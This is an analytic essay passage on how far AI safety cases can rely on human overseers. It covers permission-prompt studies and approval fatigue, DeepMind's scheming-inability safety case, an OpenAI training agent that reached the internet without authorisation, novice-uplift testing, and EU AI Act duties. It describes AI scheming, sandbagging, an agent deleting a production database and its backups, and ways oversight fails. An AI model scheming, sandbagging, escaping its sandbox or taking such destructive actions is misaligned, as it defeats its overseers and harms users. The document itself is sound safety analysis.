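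Even an attentive user may not catch a dangerous action in time. Anthropic acknowledges on the same page that Claude could act on malicious instructions "before you notice", and that users can't monitor a scheduled task in real time while they are away. It also tells users that they "remain responsible" for everything Claude does on their behalf.

OpenAI gave similar advice about an agent that it has since replaced. Its help page, *ChatGPT agent*, says that using the agent "does not require technical skills" and tells people to stop a task immediately "if something seems suspicious". People often need technical skill to recognize suspicious behavior, even if they can start a task without it.

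### A planted command

A permission prompt requires less of users than general watchfulness does. The agent stops, shows its proposed action and waits for the user to approve or refuse it. Claude Code used to ask by default before every command and every file change. Anthropic called this "a safe default" in *Auto mode for Claude Code*. That description depends on the operator assumption that users will refuse dangerous commands.

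Anthropic later tested this assumption and published the results in *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). It hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor to do coding work in a test environment. The testers knew they were in an evaluation, but not which behavior it measured. Partway through each session, one permission prompt showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. Only the displayed text changed, so the dangerous command could not run.

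Of the 1,053 testers, 143 (13.6%) refused the command. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. An automated check did better on the same commands, and in August Anthropic made it the default in Claude Code for individual and team subscribers.

There is a case for blaming the testers. The command was clearly dangerous, the prompt appeared in time for a refusal to prevent the harm, and refusing took no special technique. The task was also possible, since 143 people managed it.

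But 86% of the testers didn't manage it, and they were professionals. A safety case depends on what users will probably do, and in this study they usually approved. Lack of skill also doesn't explain the fall from 17% to 5% very well, since people don't forget what a dangerous command looks like in the course of a session. It looks more like approval fatigue, in which people pay less attention to each request after approving many others. Researchers have seen the same thing with browser warnings and security dialogs, according to a review of earlier work by Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Let the Agent Do It?*

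The decline could have another cause. Anthropic doesn't say whether it randomized when the planted command appeared. If it didn't, the testers who saw it after answering 50 prompts may have been the ones who clicked through quickly from the start.

### How far to trust the 13.6%

With 1,053 people, chance alone would move the result by only about two percentage points either way. The setting is a bigger problem, because the testers weren't working on their own code and had nothing to lose. Some may have recognized the command and approved it anyway, reasonably assuming that a test environment contains nothing valuable, and the study would have counted that as a miss. Someone working on their own company's database might read more carefully.

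Other features of the study could have raised the rate. People often take more care when they know they are being evaluated, and the testers had no deadline of their own to meet. The rate in everyday work could still be well above 13.6%, but it would have to be several times higher for manual approval to stop most dangerous commands.

Anthropic also had a commercial reason to welcome the result. Prompts interrupt the work, and the company sells agents that can run for hours on their own. Anthropic reports in the same post that business users of the automated check complete about 25% more code changes. Willison (2026), in *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, agreed that "confirmation fatigue is real" but wanted more independent confirmation of Anthropic's claims about prompt injection.

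Some independent evidence on permission prompts shows a much higher catch rate. Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, asked 113 people from outside the software industry to supervise an agent through a simulated day of email, travel and purchases. Seven of the agent's 18 actions went beyond what the user had asked for, such as reading private messages or buying a $25 airport lounge pass. The 34 participants who had to approve or refuse every action blocked those seven 59.6% of the time. The rate was about 68% without one of the seven, a call to the airport to confirm a flight, which nearly everyone approved and many people would probably welcome.

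Yan's participants had nothing at stake either, so low stakes alone probably don't explain why Anthropic's testers did so badly. The prompts were very different, though. Yan described each action in plain language, including the amount of money or the recipient. Participants saw only 18 prompts, and more than a third of them should have been refused, whereas a programmer may approve dozens of harmless commands before a dangerous one appears. The studies also measured different things, since an unwanted lounge pass is much less serious than a destructive command. Together they suggest that people can use prompts reasonably well when the prompts are few and easy to understand, although even Yan's participants allowed 40% of the unrequested actions.

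### Why people reject plans and approve commands

Anthropic reports that people approve 97% of Claude Code's permission prompts in ordinary use. They reject 39% of the plans that Claude presents for approval.

The 97% figure is weak evidence of carelessness. If one command in 1,000 is dangerous, a perfect reviewer who cared only about danger would approve 99.9% of all commands. The planted command is better evidence because everyone should have refused it.

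The high rejection rate for plans shows that users will push back when they have a reason to, but that reason may have little to do with danger. Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026), in *From Delegation to Action Approval*, surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents. 65% said they stepped in when the agent misunderstood the task or headed in the wrong direction, and only 34% because it was about to run a risky or destructive command. A plan describes the work in terms of what the user wanted, so the user can easily see when it's wrong.

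Approving a good plan doesn't make the later commands safe. Experienced developers often treat the plan as a "faithful proxy" for what the agent will do, according to *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026). Suppose the plan is to clear out old test data. The user may sensibly approve it, but only the command determines which data the agent deletes.

The command may not make this clear either. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analyzes 290 reports of problems with agents and users' files. In 105 of them, user review was part of the problem. In 80 reports, the agent's actions were approved automatically, and in 31, the prompt didn't give users enough information (some reports are in both groups). Prompts typically show a command but not its effect on the user's files. Even a short, routine-looking command can run a script whose contents the prompt doesn't show. A careful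 programmer could read the script first, but doing that for every prompt would use up much of the time the agent saves.

Many people therefore stop looking at prompts. Anthropic found that in June 2026, about half of the active users of Claude Code's terminal version had written a rule that let some commands run without a prompt. A quarter of interactive sessions began with permission checks switched off. Willison, who had objected on behalf of beginners to Cowork's advice, admitted to the same habit.

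Salerno and colleagues interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed 115. They argue that software shouldn't treat repeated approval as a stable preference, because it may only reflect fatigue. Someone who clicks "don't ask again" at the fiftieth prompt may just want to get on with the work.

Letting people set their own rules in advance didn't solve this problem in Yan's experiment. One group of 35 participants chose "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four kinds of action, such as spending money or deleting something. They chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, and when the agent asked about an action outside the task, they approved it two-thirds of the time. The share of these actions they blocked was about 20 percentage points lower than among people who decided on every action individually. Participants in every group reported feeling highly in control, so a user's sense of control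 is poor evidence that a permission system works.

### From a catch rate to a number of accidents

As in the earlier example of a coding agent's safety case, if the agent proposes *N* dangerous actions and users catch a share *c*, *N*(1 − *c*) go ahead. For 1,000 dangerous actions, a safety case that assumed a 90% catch rate would be far too optimistic if users behaved like Anthropic's testers:

| Catch rate | Actions that go ahead |
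|---|---|
| 90% (assumed) | 100 |
| 17% (early in a session) | 830 |
| 13.6% (all testers) | 864 |
| 5% (after 50 or more prompts) | 950 |

The overall figure of 864 depends partly on how long the testers' sessions were. Anthropic analyzed about 400,000 sessions and found that Claude Code users spend an average of 20 hours a week with the tool. Those who approve every command by hand may therefore spend much of that time closer to the 5% rate.

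These figures don't predict the number of accidents, which also depends on *N*. A developer can reduce *N* by making the agent less likely to propose dangerous actions. Halving *N* would prevent as many accidents as raising the catch rate from 13.6% to 56.8%, without requiring anyone to pay more attention.

When users differ in skill, the overall catch rate is a weighted average:

*c* = *s*₁*c*₁ + *s*₂*c*₂ + … + *s*ₙ*c*ₙ.

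Here *c*₁ is the first group's catch rate and *s*₁ is its share of the dangerous actions, and so on for each group. If every user faces the same number of dangerous actions, a group's share is its share of the users. Otherwise, people who use the agent all day count for more than people who try it once a month.

In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) gave 36 people programming tasks with a coding agent that sometimes wrote code with a hidden defect. The code passed the checks supplied with the task, so participants had to find the defect by reading the code or testing it themselves. Beginners found and fixed 16.7% of these defects, intermediate programmers 39.1% and advanced programmers 57.1%. The study had only six beginners and seven advanced programmers, and finding a defect is a different task from refusing a dangerous command, so these rates can't be used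 to predict what happens with real permission prompts.

Now suppose, with invented shares, that a company first sells its agent mainly to experts and later to almost anyone:

| | Catch rate | Share at launch | Share after wider release |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beginners | 16.7% | 10% | 60% |
| Intermediate | 39.1% | 40% | 30% |
| Advanced | 57.1% | 50% | 10% |
| Overall catch rate | | 45.9% | 27.5% |
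| Go ahead, out of 1,000 | | 541 | 725 |

After the wider release, 184 more of every 1,000 dangerous actions go ahead, although the software hasn't changed and each kind of user is as careful as before. Training the advanced users better would do little to fix this, because even if they caught every dangerous action in their own sessions, about 680 of every 1,000 overall would still go ahead.

People who have switched off the prompts catch none of the dangerous actions. If they face a quarter of those actions and everyone else catches 13.6%, the overall catch rate falls to 10.2%. A company that tests only people who still see the prompts will overestimate the overall rate.

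### Who can review a high-stakes change

Despite its study, Anthropic recommends that people review Claude's actions themselves for "high-stakes changes to production infrastructure", meaning the live systems a business runs on. Someone who deliberately reviews one important change would probably catch more than a tester who has just approved 50 harmless commands. But the study didn't measure how much more, and it is unclear how many users are able to do this review.

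Being a professional developer doesn't ensure that someone will check an agent's actions closely. In the survey by Wu and colleagues, 64% of developers said they often approved at least one type of agent action without close review. The figure was nearly as high, at 61%, among those who carefully reviewed most or all of the code an agent wrote. Among developers who knew of a security or privacy problem involving agents, 70% often approved actions this way, compared with 43% of those who didn't. The 65 developers who worked on systems where a failure could cause physical, medical or operational harm reported less scrutiny than the others for six of the seven types of action.

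The survey relies on volunteers' descriptions of their own habits, and some of them may know which actions are safe to approve without close review. But it gives no reason to assume that people look more closely when more is at stake.

Experienced users may supervise differently. The Decoder reports, from Anthropic's data, that new users let Claude Code run without any approvals in about 20% of sessions, and that users give it more freedom as they gain experience. Wu and colleagues cite the same data to show that experienced users also interrupt the agent more often. Interrupting is a sensible way to catch an agent that has misunderstood the task, provided its mistakes are easy to undo. It would not have helped at PocketOS, where the agent deleted the database and its backups in nine seconds.

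Reviewers also can't be relied on to know when they have missed something. In the experiment by Dissanayake and colleagues, participants rated their confidence at 4 or 5 out of 5 in 34 of the 43 tasks where they failed to fix the hidden defect. They spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks where they succeeded and 5.8 on tasks where they failed. Experience with AI agents made no clear difference, but programming skill did.

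Reviewers' alertness may also fade quickly after they see an agent fail. In a small sample, participants fixed a hidden defect in 12 of 24 cases when it came straight after a task in which the agent had visibly failed, but in only 1 of 11 when there was one task with correct code in between.

A reviewer of a high-stakes change needs to know what the live system contains and what the command will do to it, and needs enough time to check and the authority to refuse. A large company may have a database administrator who can do this, and Amazon introduced mandatory peer review after the Kiro outage. In a small company, the only available reviewer may be the person who gave the job to an agent because they lacked the time or expertise to do it. Cowork's users are often in the same position. Anthropic advises them to switch to manual approval when a mistake would be hard to undo, but seeing a command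 before it runs is little help to an office worker who can't understand it.

Developers could make this review easier by asking less often and explaining more. In the survey by Wu and colleagues, 65% wanted agents to check in before changing critical, production or security-sensitive code. Salerno and colleagues recommend that prompts explain an action's consequences more clearly, including whether the user can reverse it. For example, a prompt could warn that a command will permanently delete the live customer database and its backups. The owner of a car rental software company would understand this warning without knowing the command.

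Anthropic could test such prompts the way medical device makers test their products, with participants who resemble actual customers. For Cowork, that would mean office workers using realistic copies of their own files. The dangerous request would appear late in a long day of harmless ones.

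## What frontier AI risk assessments assume about users and overseers

The largest AI companies also assess whether their most capable models, known as frontier models, could contribute to a disaster. These assessments depend on assumptions about the company's staff, who are supposed to notice if a model does something dangerous, and about outsiders who might use the model to do harm.

An assessment is too optimistic if it overestimates the skill of staff or underestimates the skill of wrongdoers. A company therefore can't be cautious by assuming the same level of skill for everyone.

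### The overseers in DeepMind's safety case

In 2025 researchers at Google DeepMind, led by Mary Phuong, published a safety case for the model Gemini 2.5 Pro. It dealt with scheming, in which a model covertly pursues goals that its developer didn't intend. The researchers didn't try to prove that the model's goals were good, which would be harder. They argued that it was unable to cause severe harm by scheming, in two steps:

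1. To cause severe harm, a scheming model would have to be as stealthy as the most skilled humans. It would also need situational awareness, which is an understanding of what it is and how people are using it.
2. In tests, Gemini 2.5 Pro did not show both of these abilities at the necessary level.

The first step includes an assumption about how well people oversee others. DeepMind argued that companies' oversight of their employees has historically prevented all but the most skilled from sabotaging or taking over the company, so an AI system under comparable oversight would need the same skill. It therefore set the bar at the stealth of the most skilled humans. If the overseers are worse than DeepMind assumed, the bar is too high, and a model that falls well short of it could still be dangerous.

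In *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case*, Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026) report that DeepMind gave little support for its claim about oversight. Six outside reviewers spent about a day a week on the safety case for three months. DeepMind had labeled the evidence for the claim "threat modelling and examples", but the reviewers found no worked examples, case studies or data, and called the claim an "intuitive analogy" between AI systems and employees.

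The analogy is weak partly because the good record of human oversight could also be explained by how few employees ever try to wreck their company. Suppose two of Google's roughly 185,000 employees had tried, and its controls stopped only half of such attempts. There would still be a one-in-four chance that both attempts failed, so a clean record would be poor evidence that the controls were good. If a model had a harmful goal, every copy would probably share it, so attempts might not be rare.

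The reviewers also looked for cases in which people under ordinary oversight had caused severe harm. In July 2024 a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed 8.5 million Windows computers, at an estimated cost of $2 billion or more in the UK alone. In 2012 the trading firm Knight Capital released faulty code that sent more than four million orders to the market in 45 minutes and lost the firm over $460 million. Knight is the weaker example, because DeepMind's paper didn't define severe harm and the loss falls short of the $1 billion in the reviewers' own definition. Both were accidents, but that doesn't help DeepMind's argument much, since a harmful change should be harder to catch when someone is trying to hide it.

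DeepMind's safety case applied to "internal deployment", but Barrett and colleagues couldn't tell which teams would use the model, for what, or who would check its work. The term could have meant use by a few researchers, or by engineers across Google working on Search, Android and Gmail. Oversight adequate for the researchers could be far too limited for the engineers.

The reviewers' last objection concerns the overseers. AI systems can work faster than employees and produce more than people can review. Overseers get tired of alerts, run short of time and can be misled by what the model writes. They are also prone to automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without checking it enough. Anthropic's study of permission prompts, in which most professional testers approved a plainly dangerous command, suggests these worries are realistic.

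But neither that study nor the review measured how well DeepMind's own staff oversee its models. The review shows that the assumption lacks support, but the assumption could still be true. DeepMind listed several ways the argument might fail, including some involving oversight. It called them important but expected the safety case to hold in the near future. The reviewers objected that DeepMind hadn't estimated how large these remaining risks were or explained why they were acceptable.

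It is also unclear whether DeepMind relied on the safety case when it decided to deploy the model, or published it only as research. Barrett and colleagues judged the safety case as the basis for a deployment decision, which may be a stricter standard than DeepMind meant it to meet. They praised it for being unusually explicit and said its gaps reflect the state of the field. A company that publishes a vaguer argument gives reviewers less to criticize, so it would be unfair to conclude that DeepMind is more careless than its competitors.

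### How quickly OpenAI's staff stopped a model

OpenAI has published some evidence about its overseers' speed. In September 2026, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposed requiring developers to produce structured safety documents before continuing any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and error. Ideally, these documents would be full safety cases, which the company called "an aspirational north star". In November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* described how the company protects against dangerous models at three stages: research, use by its own staff and public release.

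A Japanese news report, 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), describes the November document in detail. Before moving to the next stage, a model and its safeguards must pass a safety review. OpenAI uses four layers of protection: training the model to behave as intended, restricting what it can reach, blocking dangerous requests and actions, and monitoring it so that someone can step in. During research, OpenAI relies mostly on restricting and monitoring the model, because the company doesn't think training alone can yet prevent harm.

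On September 20 an agent in training gained limited access to the internet, which it wasn't supposed to have. OpenAI's monitoring software detected this within 15 minutes, and a person began looking into it three minutes later. Staff then took about two and a half hours to stop the job.

OpenAI now stops a job automatically if its monitoring software detects that a model has reached the internet. A central control system can also halt a research model's output within 35 seconds of an order to stop. The automatic stop is probably the more important change, since most of the delay in September came after a person had started looking. For this failure, OpenAI no longer has to assume that an employee will make the right decision quickly.

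According to 日本時事新聞, OpenAI generally requires employees who use its coding agent, Codex, to run it with an automatic reviewer, which refers actions it flags as possibly dangerous back to the employee. This should produce fewer and more relevant prompts than asking about every action, but the employee still has to recognize which flagged actions are really dangerous.

Response times don't show how often people make the right decision. If software flags a share *m* of dangerous events, and the people who receive the alerts respond correctly to a share *h* of those, together they stop

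*m* × *h*

of the events. Software that flags 95% of them, paired with staff who respond correctly to 60% of the alerts, would stop only 57%. Improving the software to 99% would raise this to about 59%, whereas improving the staff's response to 90% would raise it to about 86%.

A safety case that relies on these people should therefore include an estimate of *h* and the evidence for it. OpenAI could hold unannounced drills, including at night and after a series of false alarms, and count how often the staff on duty take the right action. DeepMind could do the same for each team that uses its models, and use the measured results instead of the analogy.

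Assumptions about users and overseers matter even before a model goes on sale. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, from May 2026, covers some models that only its own staff use, because those models could circumvent oversight.

### Why novices and experts have separate thresholds

When companies assess whether a model could help someone make a biological weapon, they ask whom it would help. Fortune (2025) reported in June that OpenAI was worried its models could soon provide "novice uplift" by enabling people with limited scientific knowledge to create dangerous weapons.

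OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, its main policy on severe risks, has two levels, High and Critical. OpenAI can't release a model that reaches High until it has sufficiently reduced the risk. A model that reaches Critical needs safeguards even while OpenAI is still developing it.

Under the April 2025 edition of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, a model reaches the High threshold for biology if it gives novices "meaningful counterfactual assistance" that enables them to create known threats, as quoted in the commentary *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*. The assistance is compared with what novices could have done using the tools available in 2021. A novice is "anyone with a basic relevant technical background", which excludes complete beginners. A model reaches the Critical threshold if it could help an expert create a highly dangerous new threat, or if it could carry out the whole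 process without human involvement.

OpenAI was rewriting the framework in August 2026, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026), but it was still applying the Critical threshold for cybersecurity in September.

These thresholds describe two different dangers. Experts can already do much of what a novice would need help with, so help with known threats changes less for them. There are also far more novices. If one person in a million wants to cause mass harm, 10 million people with a basic technical background would include about ten who do, while 10,000 experts would probably include none. Even a small rise in the novices' chance of success could then matter a great deal. The danger in helping experts is that one with a capable model might create something worse than anything that exists now.

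OpenAI also tries to help some experts by offering stronger capabilities in cybersecurity and the life sciences to specialists and researchers it has vetted. Like a pilot's license, this vetting restricts access, but OpenAI has to judge applicants' intentions as well as their skill, because a skilled applicant who deceived it would be more dangerous than an unskilled one.

### A laboratory trial with 153 novices

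The largest public test of novice uplift in a physical laboratory found no significant effect on its main measure. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) recruited 153 people in the Boston area, mostly undergraduates, with little or no hands-on laboratory experience. For eight weeks in the summer of 2025, they spent four hours a day in a laboratory working through five tasks without guidance from staff.

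The researchers randomly assigned 76 participants to use the internet without AI and 77 to use the internet plus the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. The companies' safety filters were off, so refusals by those filters can't explain the result. Everyone had four hours of training in using language models before learning which group they were in. The people who assessed the results didn't know which group a sample came from.

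The main question was how many people would complete all three core tasks. Four of the 77 with AI did (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%).

These numbers are too small to rule out a substantial effect. If two more people in the AI group had finished, that group would have come out ahead. The 95% interval runs from about a quarter of the other group's success rate to 2.6 times that rate. Hong and colleagues had planned for far more people to finish, about 19% without AI and 40% with it. With so few successes, the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success.

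Other results suggest AI helped a little. People with AI did better on four of the five tasks, though none of these differences was statistically significant in the full group. They also got further through the procedures. For 21 of the 22 intermediate steps the researchers tracked, more people completed the step with AI than without it. A pooled analysis of all the tasks estimated that AI made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with an interval from 0.74 to 2.62. The researchers chose this analysis after seeing how few people had finished, so it deserves less weight than the main result.

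The participants were also less experienced than the novices described in OpenAI's threshold. Only half were studying or had studied a biological science, and nearly a fifth came from the humanities or other nonscientific fields. People with a basic relevant background might have made better use of the models. Only one task had enough successes to check this. It showed no clear difference by experience, but the trial was too small to settle the question.

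In July 2025, while the trial was running, OpenAI treated its new ChatGPT agent as having reached the High threshold for biology. The company said this was a precaution, because it had no definitive evidence that the agent could meaningfully help a novice. The trial doesn't show that the precaution was unnecessary, since its results are compatible with both no help and a good deal of help.

### Why the result won't reassure anyone for long

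During the trial, participants gained access to OpenAI's GPT-5 on August 7 and to Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1 on August 18, four days before the trial ended. When the paper appeared in February 2026, the models it covered were at least six months old.

The models' own mistakes were part of what held the participants back. On one task, the models frequently gave wrong technical details, and participants with AI were no more likely than those without it to request the right materials. A more accurate model would remove that obstacle even if no one learned to write better prompts.

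The participants may also have used the models poorly. Forty percent of those with AI never uploaded a picture to the model. Hong and colleagues suggest that using the models well may take more expertise than people gained from the four-hour training and the weeks of practice that followed. But people who used the models more didn't do better on the task where the researchers could check, so it's hard to tell whether the participants lacked skill or the models lacked useful help to offer. Both groups said YouTube was their most helpful resource, perhaps because handling equipment is easier to learn by watching someone do it.

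If the problem was users' lack of skill, that problem may not last. People are getting more practice with AI, and one skilled person can build a tool that many unskilled people use. Hong and colleagues give similar reasons, such as easier interfaces and tools that automate laboratory work, when they warn against treating their result as a worst-case estimate.

In cybersecurity, OpenAI has already described a model that needs much less from its user. *Path to Astra*, published in September 2026, concluded that OpenAI's model Astra was the first to reach the Critical threshold. With the right tools and access, Astra could find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and develop ways to exploit them "without a person guiding each step". The fact that most users are bad at prompting would be little reassurance about such a model.

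To find out how much protection users' lack of skill still provides, researchers would need to give the same tasks to novices with a model, experts with the same model, and the model alone. If the experts did well and the other two did badly, the task would still depend on human skill. If the model alone did about as well as the experts, the novices would mostly be struggling to get the model to do what it can already do, and better software could quickly remove that difficulty. For laboratory work, researchers could test the model alone only on planning and advice, unless it controlled equipment.

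### When expert testing is cautious and when it is flattering

Elicitation is the prompting, tools and effort that evaluators use to bring out a model's best performance. They should try very hard when testing for dangerous abilities, because if they give up too early, they may call a model safe when someone more persistent could use it to do serious harm. A company can't easily recall a model once people have downloaded its weights.

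The same effort overstates how much a product helps the public. Imagine a model that gets a problem right 30% of the time. An evaluator who makes ten independent attempts has a 97% chance (1 − 0.7^10) of getting at least one right answer. For a dangerous task, 97% is the more sensible figure to use, provided a wrongdoer could also keep trying and recognize the right answer. But a patient who asks once has a 30% chance of getting the right answer, and may not be able to tell whether it is right.

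| What the company wants to claim | Test that could expose a false claim |
|---|---|
| The model can't help people do serious harm | Skilled people try hard to get its best performance |
| The model helps the public | Ordinary people use the released product as they normally would |
| Staff will stop a dangerous model | Staff respond to realistic drills during normal work |

In each row, the test makes the company's claim harder to support. A company that reverses the first two tests, citing novices' failures as evidence of safety and experts' successes as evidence of benefit, has chosen the most favorable evidence both times. In the Oxford medical trial, for instance, the models alone named a relevant condition far more often than people using them did.

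Assuming that wrongdoers are skilled is consistent with assuming that patients aren't, because the two assumptions guard against different mistakes and don't have to describe the same person. A few wrongdoers who find a good method can cause a disaster even if most would have failed, while a health product has to work for most of the people who use it.

Expert testing can also overstate danger. If evaluators spend months getting a model to do something, a novice may have no realistic way to repeat it, and restrictions based on that result could keep a useful model from honest researchers. When a threshold concerns novices, evaluators should therefore explain how a novice could get the same help, for example through a tool someone else has built. Hong's trial can help check that explanation, but it can't replace the search for the model's best performance.

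Testing by experts can also understate danger because a model may sandbag, or deliberately do worse on a test than it could. Barrett and colleagues point out that DeepMind hadn't ruled this out. They think behavioral tests alone can't give enough confidence for a decision with such high stakes.

DeepMind's safety case had a similar inconsistency. DeepMind tested the model's abilities directly but largely assumed the overseers' ability. Gemini 2.5 Pro's weak performance on the stealth tests was reassuring only relative to the ability of the people overseeing it, which nobody had tested.

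## European rules on competent users and foreseeable misuse

The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, legally requires competent oversight of some AI systems, which DeepMind only assumed would happen. The maker of a high-risk AI system has to design it so that people can supervise it, and a business that uses the system has to assign that supervision to someone competent. But most of these duties don't apply yet, because the EU postponed them in July 2026. A separate EU law determines when makers have to compensate people for defective products and covers software placed on the market after December 9, 2026.

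### Who has to be competent

The Act divides responsibility by role. In the European Commission's online text of Article 3, the maker of an AI system is its "provider", and a business or public body that uses the system is a "deployer". People who use AI for personal, nonprofessional purposes aren't deployers, so the Act places duties on a clinic that uses AI but none on a patient using a chatbot at home.

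The heaviest duties apply to high-risk systems. Some systems are high-risk because of their use, such as choosing job applicants or assessing credit. Others are high-risk because they are regulated products, or safety components of regulated products, that need an outside body's approval, as many medical devices do.

Article 3 also makes it harder for a maker to narrow a product's purpose after an accident, because the intended purpose includes what the maker wrote in "promotional or sales materials" as well as in the instructions.

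Article 9 requires the maker of a high-risk system to estimate the risks of both intended use and foreseeable misuse. The maker has to reduce those risks through design as far as is technically feasible, add controls for risks it can't eliminate, and provide information and, where appropriate, training. It also has to consider how much knowledge, experience and training it can expect the deployer to have, so it shouldn't design a system that depends on the deployer finding an ideal overseer.

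That duty is weaker than it could be, because the maker only has to give "due consideration" to the deployer's knowledge. The maker must test whether the system performs consistently, against thresholds set in advance, but Article 9 doesn't require a test with typical overseers, although American guidance on medical devices recommends one. The maker also has to estimate the risks of foreseeable misuse, but the clause that requires countermeasures refers only to the risks of intended use. A later paragraph refers to both, so a court would probably read the duty to take countermeasures as covering misuse too.

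Article 14 requires the maker to enable overseers to understand the system's limitations, notice malfunctions, stay aware of automation bias, interpret the output, override it and stop the system. Article 13 requires instructions that describe these oversight measures, the system's tested accuracy, and any foreseeable misuse that could endanger people.

Article 26 requires the deployer to follow the instructions, choose overseers with "the necessary competence, training and authority", and support them. If the deployer has reason to think that the system may be dangerous even when used as instructed, it must inform the authorities and the maker or distributor, and stop using the system.

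Laux and Ruschemeier (2025), in *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, describe the division of responsibility for automation bias as asymmetric. Article 14 mentions it among the maker's duties, but Article 26, which sets out the deployer's duties, does not. Yet a maker can only put a reminder on the screen, while the deployer decides how many scans an employee has to check in an hour. Article 26's closest reference to that workload is the word "support".

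### Duties in force and duties postponed

The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, amended the Act from July 27, 2026. It weakened the duty to train staff and postponed the duties in Articles 9, 13, 14 and 26.

| Duty | Who owes it | When it applies |
|---|---|---|
| Support staff's AI literacy (Article 4) | Makers and deployers | Since February 2025; weakened in July 2026 |
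| Make sure people know they are dealing with AI (Article 50) | Makers | Since August 2, 2026 |
| Keep AI from producing sexual images of real people without consent (Article 5) | Makers and deployers | Since December 2, 2026 |
| Manage risks, write instructions, design for oversight (Articles 9, 13 and 14) | Makers of high-risk systems | From December 2, 2027, or August 2, 2028 for regulated products |
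| Assign competent overseers (Article 26) | Deployers of high-risk systems | Same dates |

Article 4 originally required makers and deployers to do their best to ensure that staff who work with AI had sufficient AI literacy. Now they have to take measures to "support the development" of that literacy, and don't have to guarantee that anyone reaches a particular level. The European Parliament and Council explained that the stricter duty didn't suit every organization and was a burden, particularly for smaller companies. Their concern is reasonable, but an employer who shows staff one short video could now argue that it has complied.

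The official reason for postponing the high-risk rules is that technical standards and national authorities weren't ready. In *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, the legal scholar Raposo (2026) says she thinks the Act demands too much of high-risk systems, but she calls the changes more cosmetic than real and writes that Brussels "only bought (itself) more time".

For some products the delay may be permanent. If a maker has sold at least one unit of a model before the deadline, it can keep selling that model without meeting the high-risk rules, as long as it doesn't significantly change the design. The exemption also covers deployers, so a private clinic that buys such a model in 2029 would have no duty under Article 26 to assign a trained overseer. Systems intended for public authorities, however, must comply by August 2, 2030. The exemption gives makers a reason to release products before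 the deadline and to describe later updates as minor.

The Commission also has to decide by August 2027 where existing product law already protects people as well as the AI Act does. For medical devices and some other regulated products, it can then limit the duties in Articles 9 to 15. That power doesn't cover Article 26, so hospitals and clinics would still have to assign competent people.

### A ban that covers bypassed safeguards

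The newest rule in force deals with foreseeable misuse more directly than any of the postponed ones. It covers AI systems that produce child sexual abuse material, or realistic sexual images of identifiable people without their consent. A maker breaks the rule by selling a system intended to produce such material, or by selling one that lacks adequate safeguards when such material is a "reasonably foreseeable and reproducible outcome".

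The European Parliament and Council wrote that makers should ensure those safeguards account for foreseeable circumvention that doesn't need significant technical changes. The safeguards can include restrictions on use, but together they have to demonstrably prevent the images or make them sufficiently unlikely. OpenAI's defense in *Raine*, that the user bypassed its protections, would be much weaker under a rule like this.

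A deployer breaks the rule only by using a system for the purpose of making such images. Someone who makes them at home for personal reasons isn't a deployer, though criminal law may apply. So in many cases the system's maker is the only party with a duty under the Act. The rule covers only this kind of harm, and chatbot makers have no equivalent duty for bad medical advice.

### Compensation for defective software

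Authorities can fine companies that break the AI Act, but the Act doesn't compensate injured people. The EU's main law on compensation is the European Parliament and Council's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024), on liability for defective products. The Commission had proposed a separate law on AI liability but withdrew it in February 2025, Law360 reported.

Member countries have to write the directive into national law by December 9, 2026, according to EU Monitor's *Directive 2024/2853*. The directive covers products placed on the market after that date. If a country misses the deadline, an injured person generally can't rely on the directive itself against a private company. Older products remain under rules from 1985, which left it unclear whether software was a product. The new directive counts software as a product, and DataGuidance notes that it treats developers of AI systems as manufacturers.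 In *Raine*, by contrast, the California court still has to decide whether ChatGPT is a product.

Liability is strict, as in California, but an injured person must prove that the product was defective and that the defect caused the harm. A product is defective if it isn't as safe as people are entitled to expect, or as safe as the law requires. Courts must consider its reasonably foreseeable use, which includes some misuse. The examples in the directive's preamble are a machine operator losing concentration and the way children behave. Under the preamble, a warning isn't enough to make an otherwise defective product safe.

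Proving a defect in software is hard for someone who can't examine it, so courts must sometimes presume one. They must do so if the maker broke a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent that kind of harm, or if it failed to disclose evidence despite a court order.

In the EU, a court can reduce or refuse compensation if the injured person's own fault contributed to the harm, but it can't reduce what the maker owes because someone else was also at fault. California allows a reduction for someone else's fault on losses such as lost companionship.

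### A clinic with an untrained overseer

Suppose a private clinic buys software that reads chest scans and counts as a high-risk medical device. The instructions require a radiologist to review every scan. The clinic gives the job to an untrained receptionist, who approves whatever the software suggests. The software marks a scan with a visible tumor as clear, the receptionist approves the result, and the patient's treatment starts a year late.

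If the high-risk rules apply, the clinic has broken Article 26, because it ignored the instructions and assigned someone who couldn't do the work. The Act puts this duty on the clinic, not the receptionist. The maximum fine for a small business is 3% of its yearly revenue or €15 million, whichever is lower, so a clinic with yearly revenue of €2 million would pay at most €60,000.

The maker wrote clear instructions, but that may not be enough. It also had to consider who would actually supervise the software, and it could have foreseen that a clinic short of radiologists might give the task to someone else. Requiring a radiologist's login to approve a scan would have made this mistake harder to make.

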